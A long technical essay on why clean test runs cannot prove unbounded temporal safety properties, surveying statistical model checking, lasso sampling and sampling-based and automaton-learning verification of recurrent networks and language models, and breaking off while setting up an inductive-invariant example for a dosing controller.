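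A clean test does support a weaker claim, which limits the probability of failure over a finite period. If the chain has run N steps without failing, and p is the probability of failure at each step, then with 95% confidence (1 − p)^N is at least 5%, so the probability of a failure in the next H steps is at most 1 − 0.05^(H/N). After a million clean steps, this bound is 0.3% for the next thousand steps and 26% for the next hundred thousand, but 95% for the next million, so a clean test provides almost no evidence of safety over a period as long as the test itself.

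The same problem arises over a long but finite service life. A pump that takes one step per second makes about 315 million steps in ten years. If p = 10⁻⁹, it has a 27% chance of failing in that time.

### The impossibility theorem

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, generalised this kind of example into a theorem. They consider a learner that tries out actions in an unknown environment, then picks a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to maximise the probability of satisfying an LTL formula. They want the learner to be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the highest possible. The learner must also be able to compute the number of samples in advance from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

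They prove that such a guarantee is possible for an LTL formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether it holds. "No dose for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always below the limit" and "eventually a dose" do not.

The proof uses two environments that a learner can't tell apart. Suppose a pump can follow schedule A or schedule B. In the first environment, each step under A has probability p of moving the pump into a resting state where it stays safe forever, and each step under B has the same probability of moving it into a permanent fault. Otherwise the pump stays where it is. In the second, A and B swap roles. For the goal "never reach the fault", the right schedule succeeds with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0, so a learner that picks the wrong one is as far from the optimum as possible.

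Until the learner has seen the pump leave its starting state, it has no information about which environment it is in. Whatever rule it follows, it then picks the right schedule with probability at most ½ in at least one of the two. N samples show no departure with probability at least (1 − p)^N, so the learner fails in that environment with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N. To keep this below δ, it needs

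N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

With δ = 5% and p = 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 billion samples. Since the learner doesn't know p, and p can be arbitrarily small, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough, even with a simulator that can start from any state.

The same pair of environments works for every other formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. For any such formula, some run can repeat a loop any number of times without settling the verdict. For "always below the limit", the loop is a permitted dose repeated forever, and an excessive dose after any number of repetitions breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues label the states so that the waiting state produces the loop, one exit continues it, and the other leads to the opposite verdict.

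They also ran existing learning algorithms on the small example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. For each value of p, the algorithms learned reliably once they had enough samples, but the number they needed rose steeply as p fell. Someone who doesn't know p can't tell whether a given run used enough samples.

The theorem doesn't directly cover verification of a finished system, where there are no actions to choose and so no wrong policy to pick, but the argument still applies. Suppose a tester wants to estimate the probability of "always safe" in the two-state chain to within 40 percentage points. After N clean steps, the tester must give an estimate. An estimate below 60% is wrong for the chain with p = 0, which always produces clean steps. An estimate of 60% or more is wrong for the chain with p = 10⁻⁹, which produces N clean steps with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N. Being right about both chains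 with 95% confidence takes about three billion steps. This is the zero-failure bound with p in place of ε, except that the tester chooses ε, while p is a property of the system and may be unknown.

### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

*Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares the information that different methods require. For properties with a horizon, observed runs are enough. For unbounded properties, earlier methods also required the full graph of the chain, its second-largest eigenvalue (which measures how slowly the chain settles down), or the number of states together with the smallest transition probability. The paper's own method requires only a lower bound p_min on the positive transition probabilities in addition to the runs.

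Their method relies on the fact that every run of a finite Markov chain ends up, with probability 1, in a set of states that it can't leave and whose members it keeps revisiting. Once a run is in such a set, the tester knows everything that can still happen and can stop. The difficulty is recognising the set without a map of the chain. The method goes as follows:

1. Record every state the run visits and every transition it takes.
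2. Look for a set of states in which the run is circling and from which it has so far shown no exit. This is the candidate.
3. Count the visits to each state in the candidate. If one of them had an exit, the run would take it with probability at least p_min at each visit, so it would miss the exit k times in a row with probability at most (1 − p_min)^k.
4. Stop when every state in the candidate has enough visits. If the run leaves the set first, wait for the next candidate and demand more visits from it.

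With p_min = 1%, 500 visits to each state leave a 0.7% chance that the run has missed an exit. The required number of visits has to rise from one candidate to the next because a run may have many false candidates, each with its own chance of error. Daca and colleagues allow the i-th candidate an error probability of δ/2^i, so that the total is at most δ. For δ = 1%, the first candidate needs 528 visits per state and each later one needs 69 more than the one before.

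To check an LTL property, the tester runs the system together with an automaton for the formula and applies the same steps to the combined states. The automaton makes no random choices, so p_min stays the same. The tester then repeats the procedure over many runs and applies an ordinary statistical test, with a small allowance for runs stopped too early.

The method took 31 seconds to settle an unbounded property of a standard benchmark model with about 1.7 × 10^15 states, while the exact method and two other sampling methods ran out of time. But it also ran out of time on a specially built chain with only 41 states, which the exact method solved in two seconds. In that chain, a run can pass through many false candidates before it reaches the real one. The speed of statistical checking depends more on how runs move through the states than on how many states there are.

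Knowing p_min makes the problem solvable in principle, but the number of samples needed can still be impractically large. If p_min is 10⁻⁹, reaching 99% confidence requires visiting each state of the candidate 4.6 billion times.

Perez and colleagues instead rely on knowing what they call the ε-recurrence time, the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state in one of these inescapable sets twice. A tester who knows T can run the system for T steps, see which states the run ended up circling in, and judge the run as if it went on forever. Cutting runs short gives a wrong verdict on at most a fraction ε of them, and sampling error adds to this. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the 18,445 runs required by the Hoeffding bound give the true probability to within two percentage points.

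In the two-state chain, T is a couple of steps if p = 0 and about 4.6 billion steps if p = 10⁻⁹, so knowing T is nearly the same as knowing the answer. Perez and colleagues also give an upper limit on T based on p_min and the number of states, but the limit grows exponentially with the number of states. With ten states and p_min = 1%, it is about 10^22 steps.

Without any such knowledge, a tester can stop each run at some large number of steps. Arora and Rao (2019), in *The Bouquet Algorithm for Model Checking Unbounded Until*, describe the usual convention for "p until q", which is to count an undecided run as one where q never comes, and they warn that this can reduce accuracy. A safety violation has the form "safe until failed", so the convention counts every undecided run as free of violations, which can make the system look safer than it is. Their algorithm avoids cutting off some runs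 by switching to exact calculation when a run reaches a state from which only a few others are reachable, but it needs the whole chain written out.

Another option is to change the property. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that a learner can get a PAC guarantee for any uniformly continuous objective. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps get scores within ε of each other. "Always safe", scored 1 or 0, fails this condition because two runs can agree for any number of steps and still get opposite scores.

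Discounting makes the score continuous. Suppose a run that first breaks the rule at step t loses 0.99^t points out of 1. Anything after step 459 then changes the score by less than 0.01, so a tester can stop there. A version of LTL whose operators expire at random has a similar effect, and Yang and colleagues prove that it is learnable too. If "always" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, the two-state chain with p = 10⁻⁹ has only about a one in ten million chance of failing before expiry, close to the perfect chain's zero. But late failures hardly count. A fatal double dose at step 1,000 lowers the discounted score by only 0.00004 points. A fixed horizon at least treats every step within it equally, so it seems the better choice for a medical device.

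### Accurate steps and inaccurate conclusions

A tester could also try to learn the whole Markov chain from recorded runs and then calculate the probability of any temporal property, including unbounded ones. But small errors in the transition probabilities can lead to large errors in the result. Suppose that at each step a pump session ends in a normal discharge with probability 0.001%, ends in an overdose with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Half of all sessions then end in an overdose. If the learned chain has 0.0015% for discharge and 0.0005% for overdose, each figure is off by only 0.0005 percentage points, but the calculated chance of an overdose is 25%.

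The error grows because a session passes through the same state 50,000 times on average, and that state's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. A fixed horizon limits this growth. Let η be the sum of the absolute errors in the transition probabilities out of any one state, here 0.001%. Each step adds at most η/2 to the error in the probability of any event, so over 100 steps the total is at most 0.05%.

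For unbounded properties, the error bound depends on how quickly a run gets decided. Call a state undecided if the event in question hasn't happened yet but is still possible. Suppose that a run starting in any undecided state reaches a decided one within ℓ steps with probability at least c, and that the learned chain has the same possible transitions as the real one. Then the error in the probability of the event is at most ℓη/c. In the example, ℓ = 1 and c = 0.002%, so the bound is 50%, twice the actual error. The condition on transitions is necessary because a chain built from plain counts gives an overdose probability zero if the recordings happen to contain none. A common remedy is Laplace smoothing, which adds a small amount to the count of every transition that could occur, but the tester has to know which ones could.

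This bound is enough to learn a single chain that is accurate for all properties of *computation tree logic* (CTL). CTL describes a state by the futures possible from it, as in "some continuation leads to a safe stop". The probability of any path property built from such descriptions, such as "eventually" or "always", reduces to the probability of staying in one set of states until the run reaches another. A finite chain has only finitely many such pairs of sets, so a single sufficiently accurate chain can cover them all.

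For LTL this is impossible, as Yang and colleagues note, citing an earlier proof. LTL formulas can express counts, and a long enough count will reveal any error in a transition probability. Suppose a transition has probability 50% in the real chain and 50.01% in the learned one. An enormous LTL formula can express that at least 500,050,000 of the first billion attempts take this transition. The formula's probability is about 0.1% in the real chain and 99.9% in the learned one. It has a finite horizon, so the impossibility here comes from demanding accuracy for every formula at once. A tester can still estimate the probability of any single finite-horizon formula by counting the runs that satisfy it.

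Learned chains can also misjudge the order of events, a weakness that matters more for systems with memory. If the tester records complete sessions, each followed to its end, a chain built from transition counts gives exactly the recorded share of sessions that ended in an overdose. This holds even if the system isn't a Markov chain, because sessions enter each intermediate state as often as they leave it. But the chain can still give the wrong probability for a sequence of events. Suppose half of all sessions have a sensor dropout, then every session goes through a routine check, and exactly the sessions with a dropout end in an overdose. The learned chain correctly gives a 50% chance of an overdose after the check. But its state at the check doesn't include whether a dropout occurred, so it gives "dropout, then overdose" a probability of 25% when the true figure is 50%, even though every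 transition frequency is exactly right. More data wouldn't help, because the recorded state leaves out information that the controller retains.

### Sampling loops

Another approach looks for violations that can go on forever. In a finite system, any long enough run revisits a state, and from there it could repeat the same cycle forever. A path followed by such a cycle is called a *lasso*. If a finite system can violate an LTL formula, some lasso violates it, so a finite path and cycle are enough to describe an infinite violation.

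Grosu and Smolka built a randomised test on this in *Monte Carlo model checking* (2005). They combine the system with a Büchi automaton for the negated formula. This is a finite-state machine that reads infinite runs and accepts those that visit certain states infinitely often. A lasso is a counterexample if its cycle contains one of those states. The test starts a random walk, chooses among the outgoing transitions with equal probability, and stops when a state repeats. If the lasso is a counterexample, the formula is false and the lasso shows why. Otherwise the test draws another, up to

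M = ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

lassos, the same number as in the zero-failure bound. If all M are clean, the chance of drawing a violating lasso is below ε, with the usual error probability δ.

Grosu and Smolka (2005), in *Monte Carlo Methods for Process Algebra*, give an example with a four-state graph that has four lassos, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛. One of the two rarest is a counterexample, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 23 draws.

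The guarantee concerns the chance that this random walk draws a violation, which can be very different from the share of lassos that are violations. Suppose the walk moves along a chain of states, at each step either returning to the start or moving on, each with probability ½, and only reaching the far end, n moves away, gives a counterexample. The chance of drawing it is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 30, one of the 31 lassos is a violation, but a 95% chance of finding it needs about 3.2 billion draws.

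How much this matters depends on where the choices come from. If they are coin flips in the real system, the violation occurs about once in a billion walks. If an attacker or an unlucky schedule makes the choices, the probability of ½ comes from the testing method and is unrelated to the risk. Grosu and Smolka acknowledge in *Quantitative Model Checking* that equal probabilities may not reflect how a system behaves, and note that for a Markov chain one can use the real probabilities.

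That paper tests a closely related algorithm on the dining philosophers problem, in which people around a table each need two forks to eat and can all end up waiting for each other. With 40 philosophers, the algorithm found a deadlock after 209 lassos, while an exhaustive search ran out of memory with only 20. It found starvation, where a given philosopher never gets to eat again, after one lasso. Deadlock freedom is a safety property and starvation freedom a liveness property, so in this case the safety property took more samples. In a version without these faults, the average lasso grew from 21 steps with four philosophers to about 15,000 with 20, and checking deadlock freedom for 20 took 19 hours.

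In *Uniform Monte-Carlo Model Checking*, Oudinet, Denise and colleagues (2011) addressed the problem of rare lassos by sampling all lassos with equal probability. Their algorithm first counts how many lassos continue from each state, then chooses each next state in proportion to that count. In the chain with n = 30, each draw now has a 1 in 31 chance of producing the violating lasso, so 92 draws give a 95% chance of finding it. On a similar chain of 100 states, their program found the violation after 70 lassos, in less than half a second, while ordinary random walks hadn't found it after two billion.

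However, no efficient algorithm can count the cycles of an arbitrary graph unless P = NP, so Oudinet and colleagues restrict themselves to graphs in which every cycle has a single entry point. They say that this covers well-structured programs and most control systems, but not arbitrary multithreaded programs. Their method also has to visit every state once before it draws the first lasso, and an exhaustive check may also be possible for a system small enough to allow that. Uniform sampling gives unlikely sequences of events the same weight as common ones, so it is better suited to finding bugs than to estimating how often they will occur in use.

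### What a neural sequence model satisfies

Almost all of these methods need runs that return to exactly the same state. A recurrent network whose hidden vector has 100 numbers of 16 bits each has a finite number of possible vectors, 2^1600, but with varying sensor readings it will practically never produce the same one twice. Without repeated vectors, the candidate sets of Daca and colleagues never form, and a random walk never closes into a lasso. If the network is modelled with real numbers and continuous inputs, a single vector typically has probability zero, and p_min doesn't exist.

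Zekri and colleagues showed that a transformer with a limited context window is a finite Markov chain. But while the window is filling, each new token makes the prefix longer, so no state can occur twice. A model with a window of 100,000 tokens can't complete a cycle in fewer than 100,000 steps, and after that it can complete one only by reproducing the entire window.

Behaviour without an end is easier to verify when the model is deterministic. If a language model always picks the most probable token and gets no new input, the same window always leads to the same continuation. If the model then repeats a phrase until the window recurs exactly, one run proves what it will do forever, without statistics. The same is true of a recurrent network whose state settles on a fixed vector under constant input.

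Random sampling of tokens creates a different problem, because softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability. A token whose score is 30 below the best one has a probability of at most 10⁻¹³. Even if states did recur, ruling out an exit this rare with 99% confidence would take nearly 50 trillion visits to each state.

Asking whether a model will ever produce a given forbidden string is also pointless if every token's probability always stays above some fixed positive number and the model never stops generating. Such a model will eventually produce the string with probability 1, and we know this without sampling. The answer is the same for safer and less safe models, which differ only in how long the string takes to appear.

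Two common features of real systems make the question meaningful again. First, many systems set the probability of unlikely tokens to exactly zero. With a cut-off at 0.1%, for instance, p_min is at least 0.1% and some strings may be impossible, although a tester still cannot use p_min because states do not repeat. Second, language models can produce a token that ends the output. If every run is certain to end, a tester can let each one finish, and the ordinary bounds apply without a horizon fixed in advance. The tester must then let even the longest runs finish, because they have had the most chances to go wrong.

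For a controller, p_min and the recurrence time would also have to cover the environment, including the rarest sensor fault and the most unusual patient. Grouping similar states into a few clusters produces clusters that recur, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A controller might visit the same cluster 500 times without incident while a number in its hidden vector slowly drifts towards a value at which the controller gives a double dose. The chance of leaving the cluster changes from visit to visit, so the earlier visits don't bound that chance for later ones.

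Fixed horizons and discounted scores need none of these assumptions. Whatever happens inside the network, 18,445 runs of 459 steps estimate the discounted score from above to within two percentage points. Claiming that a neural controller will never break a rule requires a proof. One way to prove it is to find an inductive invariant, which is a set of safe states that contains the starting state and that no step can leave.

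## Sampling experiments on recurrent networks

If a network is small enough, a tester can check every case to find exactly how often a property holds, then see how many random samples it takes to get the same answer. Vengertsev and Sherman did this with two recurrent networks that predict the next character of a text, in a paper published in the proceedings of the 2020 SafeAI workshop.

### Two networks and six properties

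Vengertsev and Sherman formulated six safety properties specifically for recurrent networks. In their model, a state is the network's hidden vector after it has read a symbol, and a computation is a trajectory. Four of the properties (high confidence, decisiveness, robustness and coverage) apply to states. The other two, long-term relationship and memorization, apply to computations.

Vengertsev and Sherman explored the model exhaustively to find the true satisfaction rate of each property, which is the share of states or computations on which it holds. They then measured how much of the model they had to sample randomly to get accurate results. Temporal properties required up to 20% of computations, while most state properties required only a small fraction. The 20% figure is the top of a range, so some temporal cases may have needed much less.

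Vengertsev and Sherman also found that the networks satisfied the state properties more often than the temporal ones. In a poster on the same work, they add that neither network satisfied the properties often enough to count as safe. Lower rates for temporal properties are unsurprising if each one requires several states to be right at once.

### What a share of 20% means

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a country of 100 million as in one of ten million, although it reaches a tenth as large a share of the people. The same is true of sampling computations, so what matters is the number sampled, and nobody can work that out from a percentage of the model without knowing how big the model is.

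The table below shows this for invented sets. It gives approximately how many draws a tester needs to estimate a satisfaction rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, if the tester never draws the same computation twice.

| Computations in the set | Draws if the property holds on half of them | Draws if it holds on 99% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,899 (49%) | 366 (3.7%) |
| 38,400 | 7,683 (20%) | 377 (1.0%) |
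| 1 million | 9,513 (1.0%) | 380 (0.04%) |
| 1 billion | 9,604 (0.001%) | 380 (0.00004%) |

In the middle column, the number of draws only doubles while the set grows by a factor of 100,000, so the share drawn falls from about half of the set to almost nothing.

For the same reason, the share depends heavily on how long the computations are. Suppose a network reads an alphabet of 27 characters. A sample that covers 20% of all three-character sequences would cover 0.7% of the four-character ones and 0.03% of the five-character ones. Longer sequences would make sampling look more efficient by this measure, even though every draw now costs more steps. (A share of computations doesn't count those steps at all, so the cost of running long trajectories comes on top of whatever the 20% reflects.)

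The 18,445 trajectories that the Hoeffding bound requires are enough for a model of any size. A tester therefore does not have to cover a fifth of a large model's computations, which would be impossible for any modern language model.

### Why temporal properties might have needed more

Both kinds of property came from the same two networks, so the gap between them still needs an explanation. The simplest candidate is that satisfaction rates for temporal properties were closer to one half, and rates near one half take the most draws to estimate. In the table's second row, a property that holds on 99% of computations needs 1% of the set, while one that holds on half needs 20%. These figures don't depend on whether the property is temporal, so a state property that held in half of all states would need just as many draws.

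This fits the other finding, that temporal properties held less often than state properties. If state properties held almost everywhere, a lower rate for temporal properties would be closer to one half, unless it fell far below one half.

Rare violations are another possible explanation for the gap, but an unlikely one, because violations of Vengertsev and Sherman's temporal properties were more common than violations of their state properties. They also asked how many samples give accurate results, which is a question about estimation. Rarity matters more to a tester who only wants to find one violation, and the share of the set sampled is then the natural measure. If the set contains 14 violations, sampling 20% of it gives a 96% chance of finding at least one, whether the set has a thousand members or a million. If there is only one violation, the tester has to sample 95% of the set for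 about the same chance.

How a sampler picks its paths could also matter, because it may draw some computations far more often than others. Oudinet and colleagues removed this unevenness from the lasso sampling of Grosu and Smolka. Suppose one computation in 100 breaks the property, but a random walk takes it half the time. An exhaustive count gives a failure rate of 1%, while the random walk's estimate converges to 50% as the number of draws grows. A sampler that discards repeats would eventually reach 1%, but only by covering most of the computations.

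This problem does not arise for a next-character network if it can read any character at any step, all computations have the same length, and the sampler chooses each character uniformly. Every computation is then equally likely. The problem appears when the sampler follows the network's own predictions or when some computations end earlier than others, because the exhaustive count still gives each computation equal weight.

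Finally, the networks may have had few computations. This could explain why the figure is as high as 20%, but probably not why it is higher than the figure for states. With 27 characters and sequences of three, there are 19,683 computations and 20,439 states, if every prefix leads to its own state. The same number of draws would then cover nearly the same share of each. If different prefixes sometimes lead to the same state, there are fewer states than computations, and the same number of draws would cover a larger share of the states.

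The two main findings make rates near one half the most plausible explanation for the gap. They make rare violations a less likely explanation and do not rule out uneven sampling. An experiment could settle much of this by comparing how many draws it takes to verify a state property and a temporal property that hold equally often in the same network. If the numbers match, whether a property is temporal does not affect the number of draws, as the theory for independent draws predicts.

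Nobody seems to have run such an experiment since, or replicated the original one. The university's publication record for Vengertsev and Sherman lists two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Their results cover two networks trained for one task, and both had to be small enough to explore completely. Sampling is unnecessary for networks of that size, because the exhaustive search that provides the ground truth already gives the answer.

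### Learning an automaton from the network

Plain sampling yields one bit of information from each trajectory. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) tried to get more out of each run by building a small finite automaton that imitates the network. Their networks read a sequence of symbols and either accept or reject it. The specification is also an automaton, and the network violates it by accepting a sequence that the specification rejects. For example, a network that recognises valid XML should never accept a document in which an opening tag has no closing tag after it.

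Their method rests on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an automaton by asking questions. It works roughly like this:

1. Ask the network whether it accepts various short sequences.
2. Group together the beginnings after which the network has given the same answers for every continuation tried so far. Each group becomes one state of the automaton.
3. Search the automaton exhaustively for a sequence that it accepts and the specification rejects. This is fast because both machines are small.
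4. If there is such a sequence, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search is over. Otherwise the automaton was wrong, and the sequence helps to correct it.
5. If there is no such sequence, compare the automaton with the network on random sequences. Any sequence that the network accepts and the automaton rejects leads to another round of learning. If none turns up, report that the property holds, with the usual ε and δ.

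Because the second step groups sequences into states, one query can provide information about many trajectories. Suppose the network's outputs after "ab" have matched its outputs after "ccab", so the automaton assigns both sequences to the same state. If a query then shows that the network rejects "ab" followed by "e", the automaton also predicts a rejection for "ccab" followed by "e", and for every other sequence that reaches that state before an "e". An automaton with 26 states and five letters has only 130 transitions, but it predicts the network's output for each of the nearly ten million sequences of length ten and for all longer ones.

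These predictions can be wrong, because an untried continuation may reveal a difference between "ab" and "ccab". The method therefore checks each predicted violation by running the network once. A finding of no violations has no such check and depends on the random comparison in the last step.

### Three methods on 138 specifications

To test the method, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random automata with up to 30 states over an alphabet of five letters. They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps) to imitate each automaton, and kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training data. They derived up to five specifications from each automaton by making it more permissive. The original automaton satisfies these specifications by construction, so any violation by the network is a learning error. This gave 30 networks and 138 specifications.

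The experiments compared three methods, with ε and δ both set to 0.05% and a time limit of ten minutes. Plain sampling draws random sequences until it finds a violation or has drawn the planned number. Extraction learns an automaton for the whole network, then checks it. The property-directed method checks each intermediate automaton during learning, as in the steps above.

| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average length of the violation | Average time | Average number of queries |
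|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 122 | 111 | 92 s | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then checking | 30 | 7 | 444 s | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 11 | 21 s | 28,318 |

Plain sampling found violations for 88% of the specifications, so high accuracy was a poor indicator of safety in these experiments. Extraction did badly because it spent most of its time learning details irrelevant to the property. Its final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method.

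The running times make the comparison between plain sampling and the property-directed method look clearer than it is. Plain sampling used the Hoeffding formula, which at these settings requires 16.6 million sequences without a violation before a property can be reported to hold. The zero-failure bound would have required about 15,200, and the property-directed method used a formula similar to that bound. At the average speed in the table, 16.6 million queries would take an hour and a half, so the 16 specifications for which plain sampling found no violation must have reached the time limit. They would account for about three quarters of its total running time. Plain sampling took roughly 25 seconds on each of the other 122, close to the property-directed method's average of 21 seconds across all specifications.

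The long plan probably helped plain sampling as well. By the same rough calculation, plain sampling drew about 79,000 sequences on average before it found a violation, so it would have had fewer than 122 successes with a limit of 15,200. A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of queries.

The property-directed method has a clearer advantage in that its violations reveal more about the fault. They were ten times shorter, and many pointed to a family of violations. In one case, a network wrongly accepted the sequence "abcee". The first four letters formed a loop in the learned automaton, which suggested that the network might make the same mistake after any number of repetitions of the loop. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tried from 1 to 100 repetitions, and the network made the mistake every time. They found similar loops for 81 of the 109 violations. Random sampling of separate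 trajectories would produce such a family only by chance.

When violations are common, this extra work doesn't save time. The team also trained seven networks to recognise contact sequences, which are chains of people who met in the right order to pass on an infection. The specification ignored the order and only required that each pair had met at some point. All three methods found a violation in every network. Plain sampling took 0.48 seconds on average and the property-directed method took 0.41, while extraction took about eleven minutes. The property-directed method found violations of length two, in which the network accepted a meeting that never happened. Plain sampling found longer ones, including one with 71 people for a network based on meetings at a conference.

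*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, tests how running time depends on sequence length. The team checked whether a network still classifies a sequence the same way after someone inserts a few meaningless symbols. They used sequences of 50 to 500 symbols and networks trained on a communication protocol and an online shop. The running time of plain sampling grew in proportion to sequence length, as the theory predicts for long draws, while the property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of length. The learned automaton avoided much of the extra running time, at least for these two networks, whose correct behaviour a small automaton can describe.

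In the same paper, the number of violations found depended heavily on how the team chose the sequences for comparing network and automaton in the last step of the method. Across the 138 specifications, the team found 94 violations when it drew sequences at random, 109 when it used the learned automaton to help draw them, and only 30 when it favoured sequences on which the network was nearly undecided. A plausible idea about where the failures are can therefore work worse than random sampling, although Khmelnitsky and colleagues suggest that a better scoring rule might improve the third result.

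### Learning only the violations

Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020), in *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use L* to learn the set of violations directly, rather than the network's behaviour. For each query, the program runs the network on a sequence and tests the property on the same sequence. The answer is yes if the network accepts the sequence and the sequence violates the property. The property can be any program that decides whether a sequence passes or fails, and in one experiment it was a Python script that counts letters in a stretch of DNA.

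If the learned set is not empty, the network certainly violates the property. The automaton can only contain an accepting state if some query returned yes, and the sequence in that query is a real violation. The automaton may also accept harmless sequences, so it describes the fault only approximately.

An empty result means that the program compared an empty automaton with the network on m random sequences and found no violation. From this, Mayr and colleagues conclude with confidence 1 − δ that the probability of the sampler drawing a violating sequence is at most about ln(1/δ)/m, the zero-failure bound. The learning algorithm adds nothing to plain random testing until there is a violation to learn from.

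They tried the method on several networks, most of which they had trained on data from a known grammar or program. These are some of the results:

| Network | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | Brackets match | No violation in about 240,000 sequences |
| Two kinds of bracket | Brackets match | Violations, but not in every run |
| Online shop | No purchase with an empty cart | Violations |
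| Online shop | No two purchases in a row | Violations |
| Cruise control | No braking event before the first acceleration | No violation in about 67,000 sequences |
| Server logs | No symbol that occurs only in abnormal logs | Violations in every run |
| Server logs | At most five occurrences of two given symbols | No violation in about 8,300 sequences |

Mayr and colleagues deliberately put forbidden sequences into the training data for the online shop to test whether the network would learn them and whether the method would detect them. The rule about two purchases in a row was harder to refute. Finding the first violation took more than half a minute on average, compared with a few seconds for the rule about the empty cart.

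Extracting an automaton first can go wrong, as it did for the cruise-control network. The direct search took half a second to establish, with 99% confidence, that at most 0.007% of sequences violated the rule. When the team instead tried to learn an automaton for the entire network, several attempts ran out of time, and all the automata they did get exceeded the size limit. Five of these violated the rule. The team then drew two million random sequences, and the network accepted none that any of these automata counted as a violation, so the apparent violations were probably errors in the automata.

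For sequences with two kinds of bracket, the team ran the search five times on the same network. At the loosest setting, four runs ended within a few hundredths of a second and found no violation, while the fifth found one after about 90 seconds. The four empty results are consistent with the bound, because each of those runs tested only about 1,500 sequences and could rule out only violation rates above roughly 0.4%. But someone who ran the search once would probably have found no violation, and could easily have taken that as proof that the network had none.

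The server-log network is the closest to a language model. It predicts the next symbol in a log, and a log is classified as normal if the network gives the whole sequence a high enough probability. On a test set of 33,600 logs, the network never classified an abnormal log as normal. But within seconds, the search found sequences that the network classified as normal even though they contained a symbol that had appeared only in abnormal logs. The two results are compatible because the test set contained realistic logs and the search tried artificial ones. They don't establish whether such sequences would ever occur on a real server.

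In this case a rule about single symbols failed and a rule about counts along the whole sequence passed, the reverse of the pattern in Vengertsev and Sherman's networks. But the pass may be weaker than it looks, because every random sequence that the network rejects satisfies the rule vacuously. The test bounds violations at 0.08% of all sequences drawn, so if the network accepts only 1% of them, up to 8% of the accepted ones could break the rule.

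In general, a better algorithm can't turn an empty result into a proof. Rice's theorem states that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of input and output. *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) proves a version of this theorem for recurrent networks, which covers any non-trivial property of the function they compute. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all networks, but it doesn't prevent a tester from settling the question for one particular network over a fixed horizon, by enumeration or by a proof tailored to that network.

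### Sampling hidden vectors that can occur

These were early experiments on small networks. Some later research uses exact checking, which Hosseini and colleagues have extended to networks with memory and to properties without a time limit. Other researchers still use sampling but pay more attention to which hidden vectors a network can reach.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with recurrent networks to cross a grid with obstacles. Each network's hidden vector had between 4 and 12 entries. The researchers asked about a state property, namely the share of hidden vectors that would make an agent at a given position choose a move that leads to a collision.

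The measured violation rate depends almost entirely on where the hidden vectors come from. On a 4 × 4 grid, a million vectors drawn uniformly gave a violation rate of 23.87%. With an exact description of the vectors that the agent's possible histories produce, the rate was 1.44%. Uniform sampling overstated the rate by a factor of almost 17 because most of the vectors it drew could never occur at that position, so most of the violations were artefacts.

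The reachable vectors can be described exactly only for tiny problems. For larger ones, Marzari and Marchesini record pairs of positions and hidden vectors while the agent is learning. They train a classifier on these pairs to predict whether a given vector can occur at a given position. Then they draw vectors uniformly, keep the ones that pass the classifier, and test the agent on those.

On the smallest grid, about 127,000 of a million vectors passed, and the violation rate among them was 1.42%, very close to the exact figure. The calculation took less than a tenth of a second, compared with almost four minutes for the exact method. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exact method hadn't finished after 45 minutes, while the sampling method estimated a violation rate of 0.79%.

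That last estimate has a stated margin of error of 2.61 percentage points, more than three times the estimate. Part of the margin comes from errors in the classifier, which more sampling can't remove. The figures also give every reachable vector equal weight, so they measure how often the agent would fail after an arbitrary possible history. In use, some histories are far more common than others, so the failure rate may differ.

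The method is also of little use when a problem is very small or violations are extremely rare. Marzari and Marchesini note that the number of samples can then approach or exceed the number of possible histories, so it is better to check them all. The networks in Vengertsev and Sherman's study were close to this point. If a sample has to cover 20% of the computations, checking every one takes only about five times as much work and leaves no statistical error.

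## Proof and exact calculation in place of sampling

No number of clean runs lets a tester rule out every nonzero failure rate. Proof and exact calculation have no sampling error. A proof covers every trajectory, including those a tester would almost never sample. An exact calculation adds up the probabilities of the trajectories that satisfy a property. Both need more access to the model than sampling does, since a proof uses its weights and a calculation uses its token probabilities. Both are generally harder for long trajectories, but one kind of proof is unaffected by length.

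### Checking one step instead of every trajectory

An inductive invariant is a set of safe states that contains the starting state and that no step can leave. If a system has one, no trajectory of any length can break the rule. The tester can therefore verify a claim about all trajectories by checking single steps, but must check them for every state in the set and every possible input.

Suppose the pump controller's hidden vector is a single number h. Whenever the controller gives a dose, h becomes 1, and at every step without a dose, h shrinks by a fifth. The controller gives a dose only if the sensors indicate that one is needed and h is below 0.3. We want to know whether the controller always follows the spacing rule.

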